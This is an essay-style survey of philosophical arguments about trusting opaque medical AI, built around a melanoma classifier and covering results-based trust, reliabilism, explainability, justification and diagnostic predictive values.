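A classifier's worth is different from its accuracy. Suppose a clinic tests two classifiers on the same 1,000 moles, of which 50 are melanomas. The first finds 45 of the melanomas and wrongly labels 40 harmless moles "malignant", so it is right about 955 moles. The second finds 48 melanomas but raises 190 false alarms, so it is right about 808. Choosing the second would mean catching three more melanomas and doing 150 more unnecessary biopsies, or 50 for each extra melanoma. That may well be worthwhile, since a biopsy leaves a small scar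 and an untreated melanoma can kill. But this is a judgement about what matters to patients, which the test results alone do not settle.

It also matters which cases a system gets right, as the computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2018. If a classifier makes mistakes only on moles that dermatologists would get wrong too, patients lose nothing when a clinic hands the work over to it. An equally accurate classifier that misses melanomas any dermatologist would have caught is worth less to patients.

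A longer record supports more trust. A classifier that has caught all of the first 30 melanomas it saw could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in ten. After it has caught 300 in a row, the true rate is unlikely to be above one in a hundred, provided that future melanomas are like the past ones. But the record can stop growing when doctors start to act on it. If the clinic sends home everyone whose mole the classifier labels "benign", no laboratory examines those moles, and another hospital may find a missed melanoma months later. To keep judging by results, the clinic must keep checking a sample of the "benign" labels.

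*A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* likewise treats trust as a provisional attitude that people should revise as evidence comes in. But besides performance, it counts transparency, accountability and ways of contesting an output as grounds for trust. Someone who judges purely by results would value these only if they improved the results or helped people measure them.

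### A label with other meanings

"Value-based trust" is not an established name for this position, and the writers who have used the phrase mostly meant something else. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) uses it for trust between software agents that ask each other to carry out tasks. In this model, agents trust each other more when they share more values. Chhogyal and colleagues compare this to the Spartan king Leonidas, who trusted his outnumbered soldiers to stand and fight at Thermopylae. He had seen them in battle before, but Chhogyal and colleagues think a better reason for his trust was that the soldiers valued courage, freedom and Sparta as he did.

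In the simplest version of the model, agent A's trust in agent B for a given task is

$$|V_A \cap V_B| - |V_A \perp V_B|$$

The first term is the number of values that A and B share, and the second is the number of A's values that conflict with one of B's. If A has four relevant values, of which B shares two and opposes one, A's trust in B is 2 − 1 = 1.

Chhogyal and colleagues contrast this with trust based on past performance, which requires no knowledge of how the other agent works. They say most earlier work on trust in computing was of that kind, including one of the first studies, by Stephen Marsh in 1994. So they use "value-based" for the *alternative* to judging by results. They want one because past performance is a poor guide to unfamiliar situations, where knowing what another agent cares about may still help. But the formula leaves out competence, and an architect who loves beauty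 as much as the client does can still design an ugly house. Their fuller model therefore adds a score for reliability to the score for shared values.

Shared values also matter in some accounts of trust in institutions. *Trust and The Acquisition and Use of Public Health Information* (Holland, Cawthra and colleagues, 2021) treats agreement in values as central to what separates trust from confident reliance.

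The phrase "value-based trust" seems to have reached medical AI in a student essay, *Philosophical evaluation of the conceptualisation of trust* (Lee, 2021). Lee found two ideas of trust in the British government's 2018 code of conduct for AI in the National Health Service. *Rationally justified trust* rests on sound evidence about the system, while *value-based trust* is an all-things-considered judgement. Lee illustrates the difference with self-driving cars in a blog post about the essay, *Is the conceptualisation of trust in NHS' code of conduct* (2021). Someone might trust a car because of its crash statistics, its training data and the methods its makers used, or they might go by the news, their friends' stories and how they feel about the brand. People trust taxis in the second way, judging by the state of the car and a chat with the driver. Lee thinks that AI is too complex for most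 people to assess in the first way, and that the code should do more to support the second.

Lee contrasts value-based trust with relying on crash statistics, which is a way of judging by results. The taxi example suggests why Lee does not think statistics are enough. A woman whom a driver has harassed may reasonably think that the average passenger's experience is a poor guide to her own. But statistics on passengers like her could address this, and her feelings about a self-driving car's brand would not tell her whether the car will crash.

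One of the code's ten principles is closer to judging by results. *Ethics is our competitive advantage* (2019), a government blog post, lists the eighth as "Generate evidence of effectiveness for the intended use and value for money". A more recent review of research on public attitudes, *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, proposes calling honesty and compassion "value-based" dimensions of trust, and reliability and ability "non–value-based" ones. Under that proposal, trust in the skin classifier because of its record would be non–value-based.

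"Value" can mean the moral values two parties share, anything a person cares about, or the worth of a result. Value-based trust here means trust based on the worth of results, much as "value-based care" in health policy means paying hospitals for how their patients fare instead of for the number of procedures. The other senses still matter somewhat, because a result's worth depends on what people care about. A patient who has already had one melanoma may gladly accept fifty biopsies to catch another, while a patient who scars badly may not.

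### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting results first in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019), though he wrote about accuracy rather than "value". Some critics had argued that doctors who act on an unexplained output fail in their duty to have reasons for their actions. London answered that doctors do this all the time. They prescribed aspirin for pain for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of how it steadies mood. They are right to do so because they have good evidence of what happens to patients who take these drugs.

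London also argued that explanations in medicine are often less secure than results. Doctors know only some of the causes at work in the body, so a treatment can make sense in theory and still fail. London traced the point to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience often succeed where people with only a theory do not.

A treatment can be harmful even when the explanation for it is clear and convincing. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress irregular beats. But when researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs.

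London concluded that where causes are poorly understood, it is a mistake to sacrifice accuracy for explanations. In a passage that Hatherley quotes, London says that anyone who wants people to trust a system should be centrally concerned with its accuracy "relative to viable alternatives". The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer an opaque classifier to an explainable one that catches as many melanomas with no more false alarms. If the opaque one catches more, people who want the explainable one have to say why explanations are worth the extra missed melanomas.

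The analogy with drugs has two weaknesses. First, aspirin is chemically the same in every hospital and human bodies don't change much from year to year, whereas a new camera or a software update can suddenly change the classifier's performance. Second, a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can defend the diagnosis that led to the prescription, even if she can't explain how the drug works. The dermatologist who relies on a "benign" label has a diagnosis she can't explain, and her only reason for accepting it is that the classifier is nearly always right about moles like this one.

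Medicine also has a long history of treatments that only seemed to work. Doctors bled their patients for centuries and could have pointed to thousands who got better afterwards, but they did not know how many would have recovered anyway. So London's argument supports trusting an unexplained treatment only when people have tested it properly. It likewise supports trusting a black box such as the skin classifier only when good trials have shown that it works.

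### Baron's argument about strong and moderate trust

London mainly discusses which systems doctors should use, while Sam Baron, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, directly addresses whether trust requires explanation. In September 2024 the Australian government published a policy on its own use of AI, which noted that low public trust was slowing the uptake of AI. In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron says the policy's remedy was to make AI explainable. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) rejects the assumption behind such policies that trust in AI requires explainability.

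The argument depends on dividing notions of trust into strong and moderate ones:

1. Strong notions of trust involve expecting goodwill or a moral commitment. It is plausible that trust of this kind requires explanation.
2. Strong trust is not appropriate for AI.
3. Moderate notions of trust, which involve no such expectation, can be appropriate for AI.
4. Moderate trust does not require explanation.
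5. So explanation is not necessary for any kind of trust that is appropriate for AI.

Baron illustrates strong trust with someone who asks a friend to look after their cat and expects the friend to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. For that expectation to be reasonable, the person needs some understanding of why the friend acts as they do. Trusting an AI system in this way would require understanding how it makes decisions. But Baron thinks people should not trust present systems this way, because they have no minds and so no goodwill or moral commitments.

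Baron may concede too much about strong trust. The cat's owner probably knows the friend is kind from years of kind behaviour, not from an explanation of the friend's thinking. Past behaviour can be evidence of goodwill as well as competence. This does not affect Baron's conclusion, which depends only on the claim that strong trust is wrong for AI, whatever such trust requires.

Baron first argues that reliance, the starting point for moderate trust, doesn't require explanation. Whether a doctor should rely on a diagnostic system depends on how accurate it is and whether it stays accurate as circumstances change, for example when hospitals in Australia or Europe use a system that has so far worked well in America. Researchers can measure both by comparing the system's outputs with the diseases people turn out to have.

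Baron argues that it can be reasonable to rely on a device even if nobody can explain how it works. This answers the objection that a driver who can't explain her car can rely on it only because somebody else can. In Baron's imaginary case, a person finds an alien device in a field and discovers that it suggests recipes. They try the recipes and like them, again and again. Nobody on Earth can explain the device, perhaps not even in principle, but after enough good dinners it seems reasonable to rely on it for the next one. Baron adds that an explanation would make it easier to rely on the device, but isn't necessary.

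Moderate trust adds something to this reliance, which may be Nguyen's unquestioning attitude or the discretionary authority that Nickel describes. Baron says that people can adopt an unquestioning attitude partly by choice, because constantly questioning a tool gets in the way of using it. This convenience explains why someone might stop questioning a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool works well. Baron's better reason is that it is reasonable to stop questioning something when there is good evidence that it has worked well over time. People already treat most of their technology this way.

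The alien device makes judging by results look easy, because the person tastes every dish and knows at once whether it is good, whereas the dermatologist may not find out for years that a "benign" label was wrong. The device's record also covers only taste. Roman cooks sweetened food and wine with syrup boiled down in lead pots, and people who judged the recipes by flavour would have rated them highly. An explanation of how the device chose ingredients might reveal a slow poison that tasting the food would not. Baron could answer that we should measure the right results, such as the health of people who eat the food, but we would first have to suspect that the food might be harming them.

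Resisting Baron's conclusion would take a kind of trust that suits a mindless system but still requires explanation. Discretionary authority is the most promising candidate. It involves expecting the system to work as it *should*, which Baron takes to mean as its makers have said it will. Suppose the makers of the skin classifier have said that its labels depend only on the mole. The dermatologist might then need to know what the labels depend on before she could reasonably expect this. She could learn a good deal by testing the classifier on pairs of photographs that differ only in, say, an ink ring. But she could not test for everything that might matter, and an explanation would be better evidence for this kind of promise than a track record.

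Baron still thinks people sometimes need explanations. Someone who receives a large debt notice from a government agency needs an explanation good enough to let them challenge it, and "the AI worked it out" is not enough. Baron also suggests that a society might choose to rely only on complex systems it understands, accepting some loss of efficiency to be morally healthier. That would be a political choice about how people want to live with their institutions, and it would not show that trusting an accurate black box is unreasonable.

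### The premise that Fan rejects

Ning Fan replied to Baron in the same year with *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*, and Robertson replied to Fan. They disagree about whether people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI system if they have a "sound inductive basis" for doing so, meaning enough good evidence from past cases to support a conclusion about future ones. Fan holds that opacity makes such a system unfit to be trusted. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

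One version of the objection is that opacity makes it impossible to soundly infer a system's future performance from its record. A record is a good guide only to similar cases, and if nobody knows what the classifier responds to, nobody knows which similarities matter. But drugs and alien devices raise the same difficulty, and people can reduce it for the classifier by testing on more skin tones, with more cameras and in more clinics. The objection therefore shows that an opaque system needs a broader record, but not that no record could be broad enough.

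Alternatively, opacity could disqualify a system no matter how good the evidence for its performance is. Baron's argument is about when trust is appropriate, but the title of Fan's reply concerns trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Perhaps being explainable is part of being trustworthy. But an engineer could work out exactly how the skin classifier arrives at its labels, tell nobody, and die the next day. If trustworthiness required that somebody could explain the labels, the classifier would have become trustworthy and then stopped being so, though every label stayed the same. That is hard to accept if trustworthiness depends on how well the classifier does its job.

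It is easier to accept if trustworthiness includes being open to correction. While the engineer was alive, somebody could have found the cause of a wrong label and perhaps fixed it. A patient might reasonably care about that as well as about the error rate. But a manufacturer that investigates every reported mistake and retrains the classifier could give her some of what she wants, even if its engineers never fully understand the network.

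Baron has the stronger argument on whether opacity always disqualifies a system. The claim that it does covers every opaque system and every kind of trust suited to machines, so a single counterexample would refute it, and the alien device is a good candidate. A weaker objection could still succeed, such as that opacity disqualifies systems whose mistakes are serious and hard to discover. Defenders of the skin classifier would need evidence about the classifier to answer that objection, because a hypothetical case about recipes would not address it.

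### Whether results justify more than reliance

Even if results can justify using a black box without understanding it, sceptics can say that this is reliance, not trust. Hatherley makes this objection to London and Lipton. Lipton wrote that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, then high enough accuracy is sufficient to show that it deserves trust. Hatherley denies that trust is only confidence.

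The objection is to the last step of value-based trust, where good results are supposed to increase trust. If trust requires something beyond reliance, results do not seem to supply it. When the clinic checks the classifier's labels against laboratory results, it gets evidence that the next label will be right, which makes it sensible to rely on that label. More laboratory results make this reliance more sensible, but they are only more evidence of the same kind. However many there are, they don't amount to goodwill or a commitment, just as more sunrises wouldn't give anyone a reason to trust the sun.

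Defenders can answer that the objection rests on a confusion between what trust is and what it is based on. Suppose a patient chooses a surgeon because almost all of the surgeon's previous patients did well. Her trust is based on results, but it consists in something more, such as letting the surgeon decide how to handle a surprise during the operation. Similarly, the dermatologist's trust in the classifier could be based on its record and consist in no longer questioning its labels, or in letting them determine who needs a biopsy. On this reading, value-based trust is a view about what can justify trust, and it is compatible with different views about what trust consists in.

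This is the best answer, but it makes value-based trust depend on other theories. A good record can justify trust in a machine if Nguyen and Nickel have described real forms of trust, but not if they have described only unusually settled forms of reliance. The record itself can't show which they have described.

On Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account, the record contributes to the further element. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that goodwill is welcome but not required. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they apply this to AI by deriving a system's obligations from its functions. Its *design functions* come from its designers' intentions, and its *etiological functions* come from a history of successful performance. Biologists, for example, say that pumping blood is the heart's function because hearts have persisted by doing it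 well. On this account, an AI system strongly disposed to fulfil both kinds of function is maximally trustworthy.

The account handles the sun well. The sun has no function to fail at, because nobody designed it or keeps it for rising on time. A new skin classifier has only the function it was designed for, and it acquires a second one from its history as the clinic keeps using it because its labels are good. Its record would then be evidence that it will perform well and also part of the reason that it ought to. But if a clinic keeps a classifier mainly because it shortens the waiting list, that history could give it the function of moving patients through quickly, which it might fulfil very well while missing melanomas.

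Sceptics will also say that this "ought" is too weak. A heart that stops pumping has failed to do what hearts ought to do, but it hasn't let its owner down the way a careless doctor would. Simion and Kelp can reply that they never claimed it had. They have shown that we can expect a machine to meet a standard, and criticise it for falling short, without treating it as a person. Whether that counts as trust again depends on how strictly we should define the word.

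The way people trust human experts slightly weakens the sceptic's position. Most patients never meet the pathologist who examines their biopsy and know nothing about the pathologist's motives, yet they readily say they trust the pathologist. The sceptic can reply that the pathologist, unlike the classifier, is answerable for mistakes. But then the two differ in whom patients can hold responsible, not in the evidence patients have that the diagnosis is correct.

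### What a clinic should do if it is only reliance

Even if the sceptics are right that the dermatologist can only rely on a classifier, not trust it, she should still prefer the one whose results are worth most to her patients, and she should still test it on patients like hers before using it. London's argument and most of Baron's also still hold, since they show that reliance does not require an explanation first.

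The clinic could still trust the people who design and use the classifier, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* agrees with Sutrop that talk of trusting AI is really about trusting them. But the classifier's record is poor evidence about some of what those people might do. A manufacturer can sell an excellent classifier and still keep quiet when it learns that the latest update misses melanomas on the scalp. To judge whether the manufacturer is trustworthy, the clinic would need to know how the company has handled past faults and whether its contract requires it to report them.

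Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Before and beyond trust* that public bodies and companies should worry less about winning the public's trust in medical AI, because trusting leaves people exposed if their trust is misplaced. They recommend first making reliance safe, through strong laws and regulators that can enforce them, and letting trust develop later if the people in charge deserve it. This is good advice even if machines can be trusted, because a patient whose melanoma is missed by a classifier needs compensation whether they trusted it or merely relied on it.

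The clinic might change how it uses the classifier more than which classifier it chooses. If trusting a machine means no longer questioning it, then staff who only rely on the classifier have not yet agreed to stop questioning it. Every month, the clinic could send the laboratory a random sample of the moles the classifier labels benign, having decided in advance how many missed melanomas would make it stop using the classifier. Deciding in advance matters because doctors used to a tool may be tempted to explain away its first few mistakes.

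It should also write down which kinds of cases the tests did not cover. If the tests included only adults, the results are very little evidence of how well the classifier will judge a mole on a six-year-old. Chhogyal and colleagues would rely on shared values in such an unfamiliar case, but the skin classifier has no values, so the dermatologist should examine the child herself.

The clinic would also change what it tells patients. A leaflet that says "You can trust our AI" encourages them to expect something that, if the sceptics are right, the classifier cannot give. The clinic could instead tell them how many melanomas the classifier missed in testing, whether the tests included people with skin like theirs, and whom to call if the mole changes.

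## How a belief in an unexplained output can be justified

A leaflet that reports how many melanomas the skin classifier missed in testing gives patients a reason to believe its next label. Whether that reason is good enough is a question for epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Philosophers call a belief *justified* if the person is entitled to hold it. A doctor who reads "benign" in a pathologist's report is justified in believing that the mole is benign, even if she couldn't have made the diagnosis herself. She wouldn't be justified if she had decided by tossing a coin, even if she turned out to be right. The classifier gives a dermatologist a label without reasons, so it is unclear which of these cases hers resembles.

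### Reliabilism and its computational version

In the 1970s the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this view *reliabilism*. Eyesight in good light is such a process, but wishful thinking is not. Someone who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she has no idea how her eyes work. Strictly, she doesn't even need to know that her eyes are reliable, as long as they are.

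Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result *computational reliabilism*. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI. They imagine a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it usually gets the dose right, staff who believe a dose is right because the system recommended it are justified, and nobody has to examine how the system works. Durán and Jongsma say their theory deals with opacity by making "no attempts to solve it".

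The staff still have to find out whether the system is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that Durán and Formanek expect people to give explicit reasons for believing a system is reliable, which Goldman did not require. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that a system's reliability gives people only "defeasible" reasons to use its outputs, meaning that later evidence can overturn them.

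Durán and Formanek also wanted to separate reliability from luck. Suppose two classifiers have each labelled ten moles correctly, but one works well and the other guesses at random. Then

$$P(\text{next label right} \mid \text{reliable}) > P(\text{next label right} \mid \text{lucky})$$

The dermatologist needs to know which classifier she has, but she would see the same ten correct labels from either one. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, therefore treats reliability as a propensity, meaning how a system would perform over a suitable range of cases, including ones it hasn't met. A good record is evidence of this propensity, as in Baron's inductive argument, but there can be other evidence too.

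### Three kinds of evidence for one classifier

Durán calls this evidence *reliability indicators* and compares it to people's reasons for believing what they see through a microscope. Its makers built it using the laws of optics, the user knows what to look for, and other scientists can dispute what the user reports. For algorithms, Durán groups the indicators under technical performance, scientific practice and the scrutiny of a wider community.

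To assess the skin classifier's technical performance, engineers would run the code on problems with known answers (verification) and compare its labels with laboratory results for moles the network had never seen (validation). They could also brighten or rotate the photographs to see whether the labels changed. They would ask who diagnosed the moles in the training photographs, since a network that learned from mistaken diagnoses may repeat them.

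Scientific practice concerns how a system draws on established science. Dermatologists know that melanomas are often asymmetrical, with irregular borders and uneven colour, so there is good reason to expect a photograph of a mole to contain evidence of whether it is malignant. Pathologists can also confirm the diagnosis under a microscope. Durán's own example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and research papers and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. This fitted what biologists knew about the drug's effect on a protein involved in the virus's entry into cells.

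The wider community can then object. Durán and Pozzi recount that Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the BenevolentAI team advised caution for those patients. With the skin classifier, other clinics could repeat the tests, regulators could examine them, and dermatologists could argue about them in journals. A critic might notice, for instance, that nearly all the melanomas in the tests were so large that any dermatologist would have caught them.

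Durán uses a neural network to show why technical performance is not enough to justify believing an output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained the network on over 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, meaning that, given one face from each group, it would pick out the "criminal" about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. They took this as evidence that the original network had not merely memorised the photographs. Durán argues that however accurate the network is, nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their face.

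The phrase "however accurate" is hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If the network kept identifying criminals correctly in every country where anyone tried it, a reliabilist would have to say that it justified belief, because it would usually yield truth (though not that a court should convict anyone on that basis). Durán could better argue that, because no accepted science connects the shape of a face with crime, the network has probably picked up some difference in how the two sets of photographs were made and will fail on new ones. On this reading, scientific practice matters because it helps people predict how a system will perform outside its tests.

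### The regress of explanations

Researchers often try to explain a black box by writing a second program, which produces a heat map or a list of the features that mattered most. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe that the second program describes the first one correctly. The second program may be biased, leave out something important, or be just as opaque as the first. A third program could explain the second, but the same question would arise about it.

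Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop this regress. Researchers could continue until they reach a program simple enough for people to check completely, but they would also have to show that every program in the chain correctly explained the next. They could instead accept one of the programs on faith.

But researchers can test an explaining program, as Peters argued in reply to Koskinen. For example, they could draw ink rings around the malignant moles in a set of photographs, train a network on them, and confirm that adding a ring to a harmless mole makes the network label it "malignant". Then they could check whether the heat maps highlight the ring. If an explaining program repeatedly finds planted clues like this, believing its heat maps is no less justified than believing the labels of a well-tested classifier. Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that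 such explanations can be justified if empirical validation constrains them.

Computational reliabilists are badly placed to object to this, because their own view faces a similar regress. Validation compares the classifier's labels with pathologists' diagnoses, but one could ask why anyone should believe the pathologists, and then why anyone should believe the evidence that supports them. Reliabilists reply that a reliable process can justify a belief before anyone has proved that it is reliable. If this reply works for pathologists, it also works for explaining programs. The regress about explaining programs also does not arise for systems that need no second program, such as a short list of rules that a doctor can read and apply by hand.

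So the argument shows only that explanations cannot replace testing. Even a perfectly accurate explanation would not show that a label was right. A network might label a mole a melanoma because it is asymmetrical and more than six millimetres across, and the mole might still be harmless. Durán and Jongsma also add transparency to the list of indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, which contradicts their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. They would have done better to call it useful rather than necessary.

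### What "reliable" leaves open

Suppose the classifier has labelled thousands of moles correctly and then labels a melanoma "benign". Durán and Pozzi point out that the classifier is still reliable under computational reliabilism, because most of its labels are true, and they ask whether doctors may go on believing its labels.

If the tests had led the clinic to expect a few missed melanomas, missing one more that was tiny and pale should barely change its trust in the classifier, since good dermatologists miss some too. But if the melanoma was a large, bleeding tumour that a medical student would have recognised, the classifier probably has a fault that the tests did not detect, and doctors should stop relying on it until somebody has investigated. A computational reliabilist can accept this, because the doctors' reasons for believing the labels were always defeasible.

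"Most of the time" is also a vague standard. The first of the two classifiers compared earlier was right about 955 of 1,000 moles. It was right in 910 of the 915 cases it labeled "benign", but in only 45 of the 85 it labeled "malignant". The second classifier found more melanomas, but only 48 of its 238 "malignant" labels were right. A doctor who gets a "malignant" label from the second classifier should believe only that there is about a one in five chance that the mole is malignant, which is enough reason to order a biopsy.

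Durán and Jongsma likewise distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. If a system correctly warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors can believe the warning with the same justification and still reasonably disagree about what to do.

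Schmidt and Blatt argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should rise with the stakes. In a well-known example they use, a driver who wants to make a deposit on Friday sees long queues at the bank and decides to come back on Saturday, remembering that it is open then. Most people would say the driver knows the bank will be open if little depends on it, but they may want the driver to check first if missing the deposit would be disastrous. Other philosophers hold that the stakes affect only what the driver should do, since the driver's evidence is the same in both cases. On either view, a clinic needs much better evidence to send patients home because of the classifier's labels than to use them for sorting old photographs.

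Schmidt and Blatt's other criticism, which has more practical consequences, is that they think it is a mistake to call the computer reliable by itself, because a belief also depends on the person reading the screen. When a rescue robot's display shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while an operator who knows the system's limits will be more cautious.

People can judge poorly even with advice from an accurate system. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI system that advised them was right 86% of the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without its advice and 53.9% with it. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. A clinic therefore has to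 test its doctors and classifier together. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes a further indicator, complementarity, which a person and a system have when they do better together than either does alone.

### Missing evidence and deliberate attacks

Because no clinic has all the evidence it would like, a handful of available indicators can dominate its verdict. Durán and Pozzi call this danger the "tyranny of the few". If the manufacturer supplies only an impressive accuracy figure, the clinic may reach a very different conclusion from the one it would have reached after reading the critics. Durán and Pozzi recommend collecting as many and as varied indicators as possible, but admit that it is unclear how many would be enough.

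Instead of counting favourable studies, it is probably more useful to ask how likely each result would have been if the classifier were bad. Three studies by the same company on the same photographs are barely better than one. A bad classifier might easily do well on its manufacturer's own photographs, but would probably fail when an independent hospital tried it on unfamiliar patients. Some medical systems have done well in development and badly in use.

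Few doctors have the time or the training to weigh all this evidence. Schmidt and Blatt would give the job to certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against public standards. They say the certifiers would need a "construction model" of the system, which lists its main parts, the design choices behind it and the problems its developers expect. This provides limited transparency about the system but does not explain individual labels.

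In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters an input, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the system gives a wrong output. A classifier could pass every ordinary test and still label a melanoma "benign" after someone tampered with the photograph. Pawlowski and González Barman discuss this problem for computational reliabilism in *Fortifying trust* (2025). Schmidt and Blatt, citing them, say the remedy may be to extend robustness testing to cover attacks, and to keep testing.

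Ordinary test results are little help here because an attacker chooses the cases. If one altered photograph in a billion would fool the classifier, it will almost never turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for it. Still, the possibility of an attack does not undermine every belief based on the classifier. If photographs go directly from the clinic's camera to the classifier and nobody can interfere with them, the dermatologist's belief is as well justified as before. The belief is less secure if another company handles the photographs and earns money from each biopsy, even though the classifier is the same. Reliability therefore depends partly on who has access to the photographs, and a clinic has to check that as well as the network.

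### Holm on explanation and validation

The dispute so far has mostly been about belief. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) compares two views of when a doctor may use a black box's output in a medical decision. The *Validation View* requires only that the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that drugs and medical devices must pass. The *Explanation View* also requires the doctor to have an explanation of why the system produced the output.

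Holm defends the Explanation View against two criticisms. Critics say that because a heat map shows only where a network found something, doctors will assume it found whatever they consider important. Holm answers that developers could add text naming the features that mattered. Critics including Koskinen also object that explanations produced afterwards are only rationalisations. Holm compares such explanations to the ideal gas law, which helps people understand how gases behave even though it inaccurately treats molecules as points that do not attract each other.

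The comparison is partly fair, but physicists have measured how far real gases depart from the law and know when to stop using it. Holm agrees that explaining programs do not yet meet that standard, and argues only that it is too early to assume they never will.

Holm's positive argument is about decisions that doctors and patients make together. In an example from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It recommends removing both breasts and lists the likely side effects, but nobody can tell her why it ranks this above the alternatives. Holm thinks the system's excellent test results are not enough to justify deferring to it here, because the patient cannot properly weigh her options.

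She does seem to be missing something important, but it may be information about how long women like her live after each treatment, how often the cancer returns, and how sure anyone is of these figures. Good studies could provide all of this without revealing anything about the network, while a perfect account of how the network combined its inputs might not help her choose. The example shows that she needs more than a bare recommendation, but it doesn't show that she needs an explanation of the system.

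Holm's conclusion is also narrower than the name "Explanation View" suggests. Holm accepts that validation can give a doctor good reason to think an output is correct, and that a doctor may sometimes defer to a system solely because of its validated accuracy. For Holm, explanations are necessary only when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. This position is compatible with computational reliabilism, a theory of when to believe an output.

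### Reasons for the decision instead of the system's reasons

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people who ask for explanations are usually asking for the wrong thing. They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

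Programs such as LIME are meant to reveal something like a system's motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues think they fail to do so. LIME's simple model matches the network only around one case, much as a straight line can touch a curve at a single point. If the network has refused Steve a loan, the line for his case may indicate that a higher income would have helped him, while the line for Stacey, elsewhere on the curve, may indicate something else. Babic and colleagues therefore regard the result as a rationalisation of one decision. They would rather ask for a justification, as an appeals court does when it examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion. The court does not normally try to discover what went on in the judge's mind.

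Suppose an algorithm has put a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Babic and colleagues would look at how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how he compares with the others in the queue. In an extreme version, fifty older white patients in poor health fill the first fifty places, and fifty younger black patients in good health, including Tom, fill the rest. This order seems hard to justify, and people can see that without knowing how the algorithm works. Knowing how it works would not make it fair, either. If a simple and otherwise fair algorithm marked patients down for driving a red sports car, understanding it perfectly would make people trust it less.

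Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) also distinguish explaining how a system reached a decision from justifying the decision, but they emphasise whether the people it affects see it as justified. That is a different standard, since people sometimes accept bad reasons and reject good ones. Babic and colleagues warn against justifications that only placate people.

Their account works well for the kidney queue, where the output is a decision about who gets what, but it is less clear how to apply it to a diagnosis. There can be good moral reasons for giving Tom a kidney, but believing that a mole is benign requires evidence, because no moral reason can make it true. If nobody can explain the label, that evidence has to come from the classifier's reliability or from the dermatologist's own examination. Babic and colleagues can accept this, because they say people can trust a model they do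 not understand if it is reliable *and* justifiable.

The two requirements apply to different parts of the dermatologist's work. The network's test results can justify her belief that a patient's mole has a 2% chance of being malignant. Whether 2% is low enough to send the patient home depends on how bad a missed melanoma would be and how much the patient minds a scar. She can give reasons for that judgment without knowing anything about the network.

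## What diagnostic accuracy shows, in tests and in clinics

When a dermatologist uses a classifier to estimate that a mole has a 2% chance of being malignant, she is applying results from testing the classifier on other people's moles to the one in front of her. To do that, she needs to know how often the classifier is right, but also how common melanoma is among her own patients and whether her patients and camera are similar enough to those used in testing.

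### From accuracy to the chance that a result is right

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are correct, and *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are correct. The first of the two skin classifiers compared earlier had a sensitivity of 90% (45 of 50 melanomas), a specificity of about 96% (910 of 950 harmless moles) and a positive predictive value of 53% (45 of 85 "malignant" labels).

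A doctor reading a test result needs its predictive value, because she doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill. Predictive value depends on *prevalence*, the share of people tested who have the disease. Suppose two clinics each give 10,000 people the same test, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Prevalence is 10% at one clinic and 1% at the other.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
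|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 900 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 90 of 1,080 (about one in twelve) |
| Missed cases | 100 | 10 |
| Negative predictive value | 8,100 of 8,200 (98.8%) | 8,910 of 8,920 (99.9%) |

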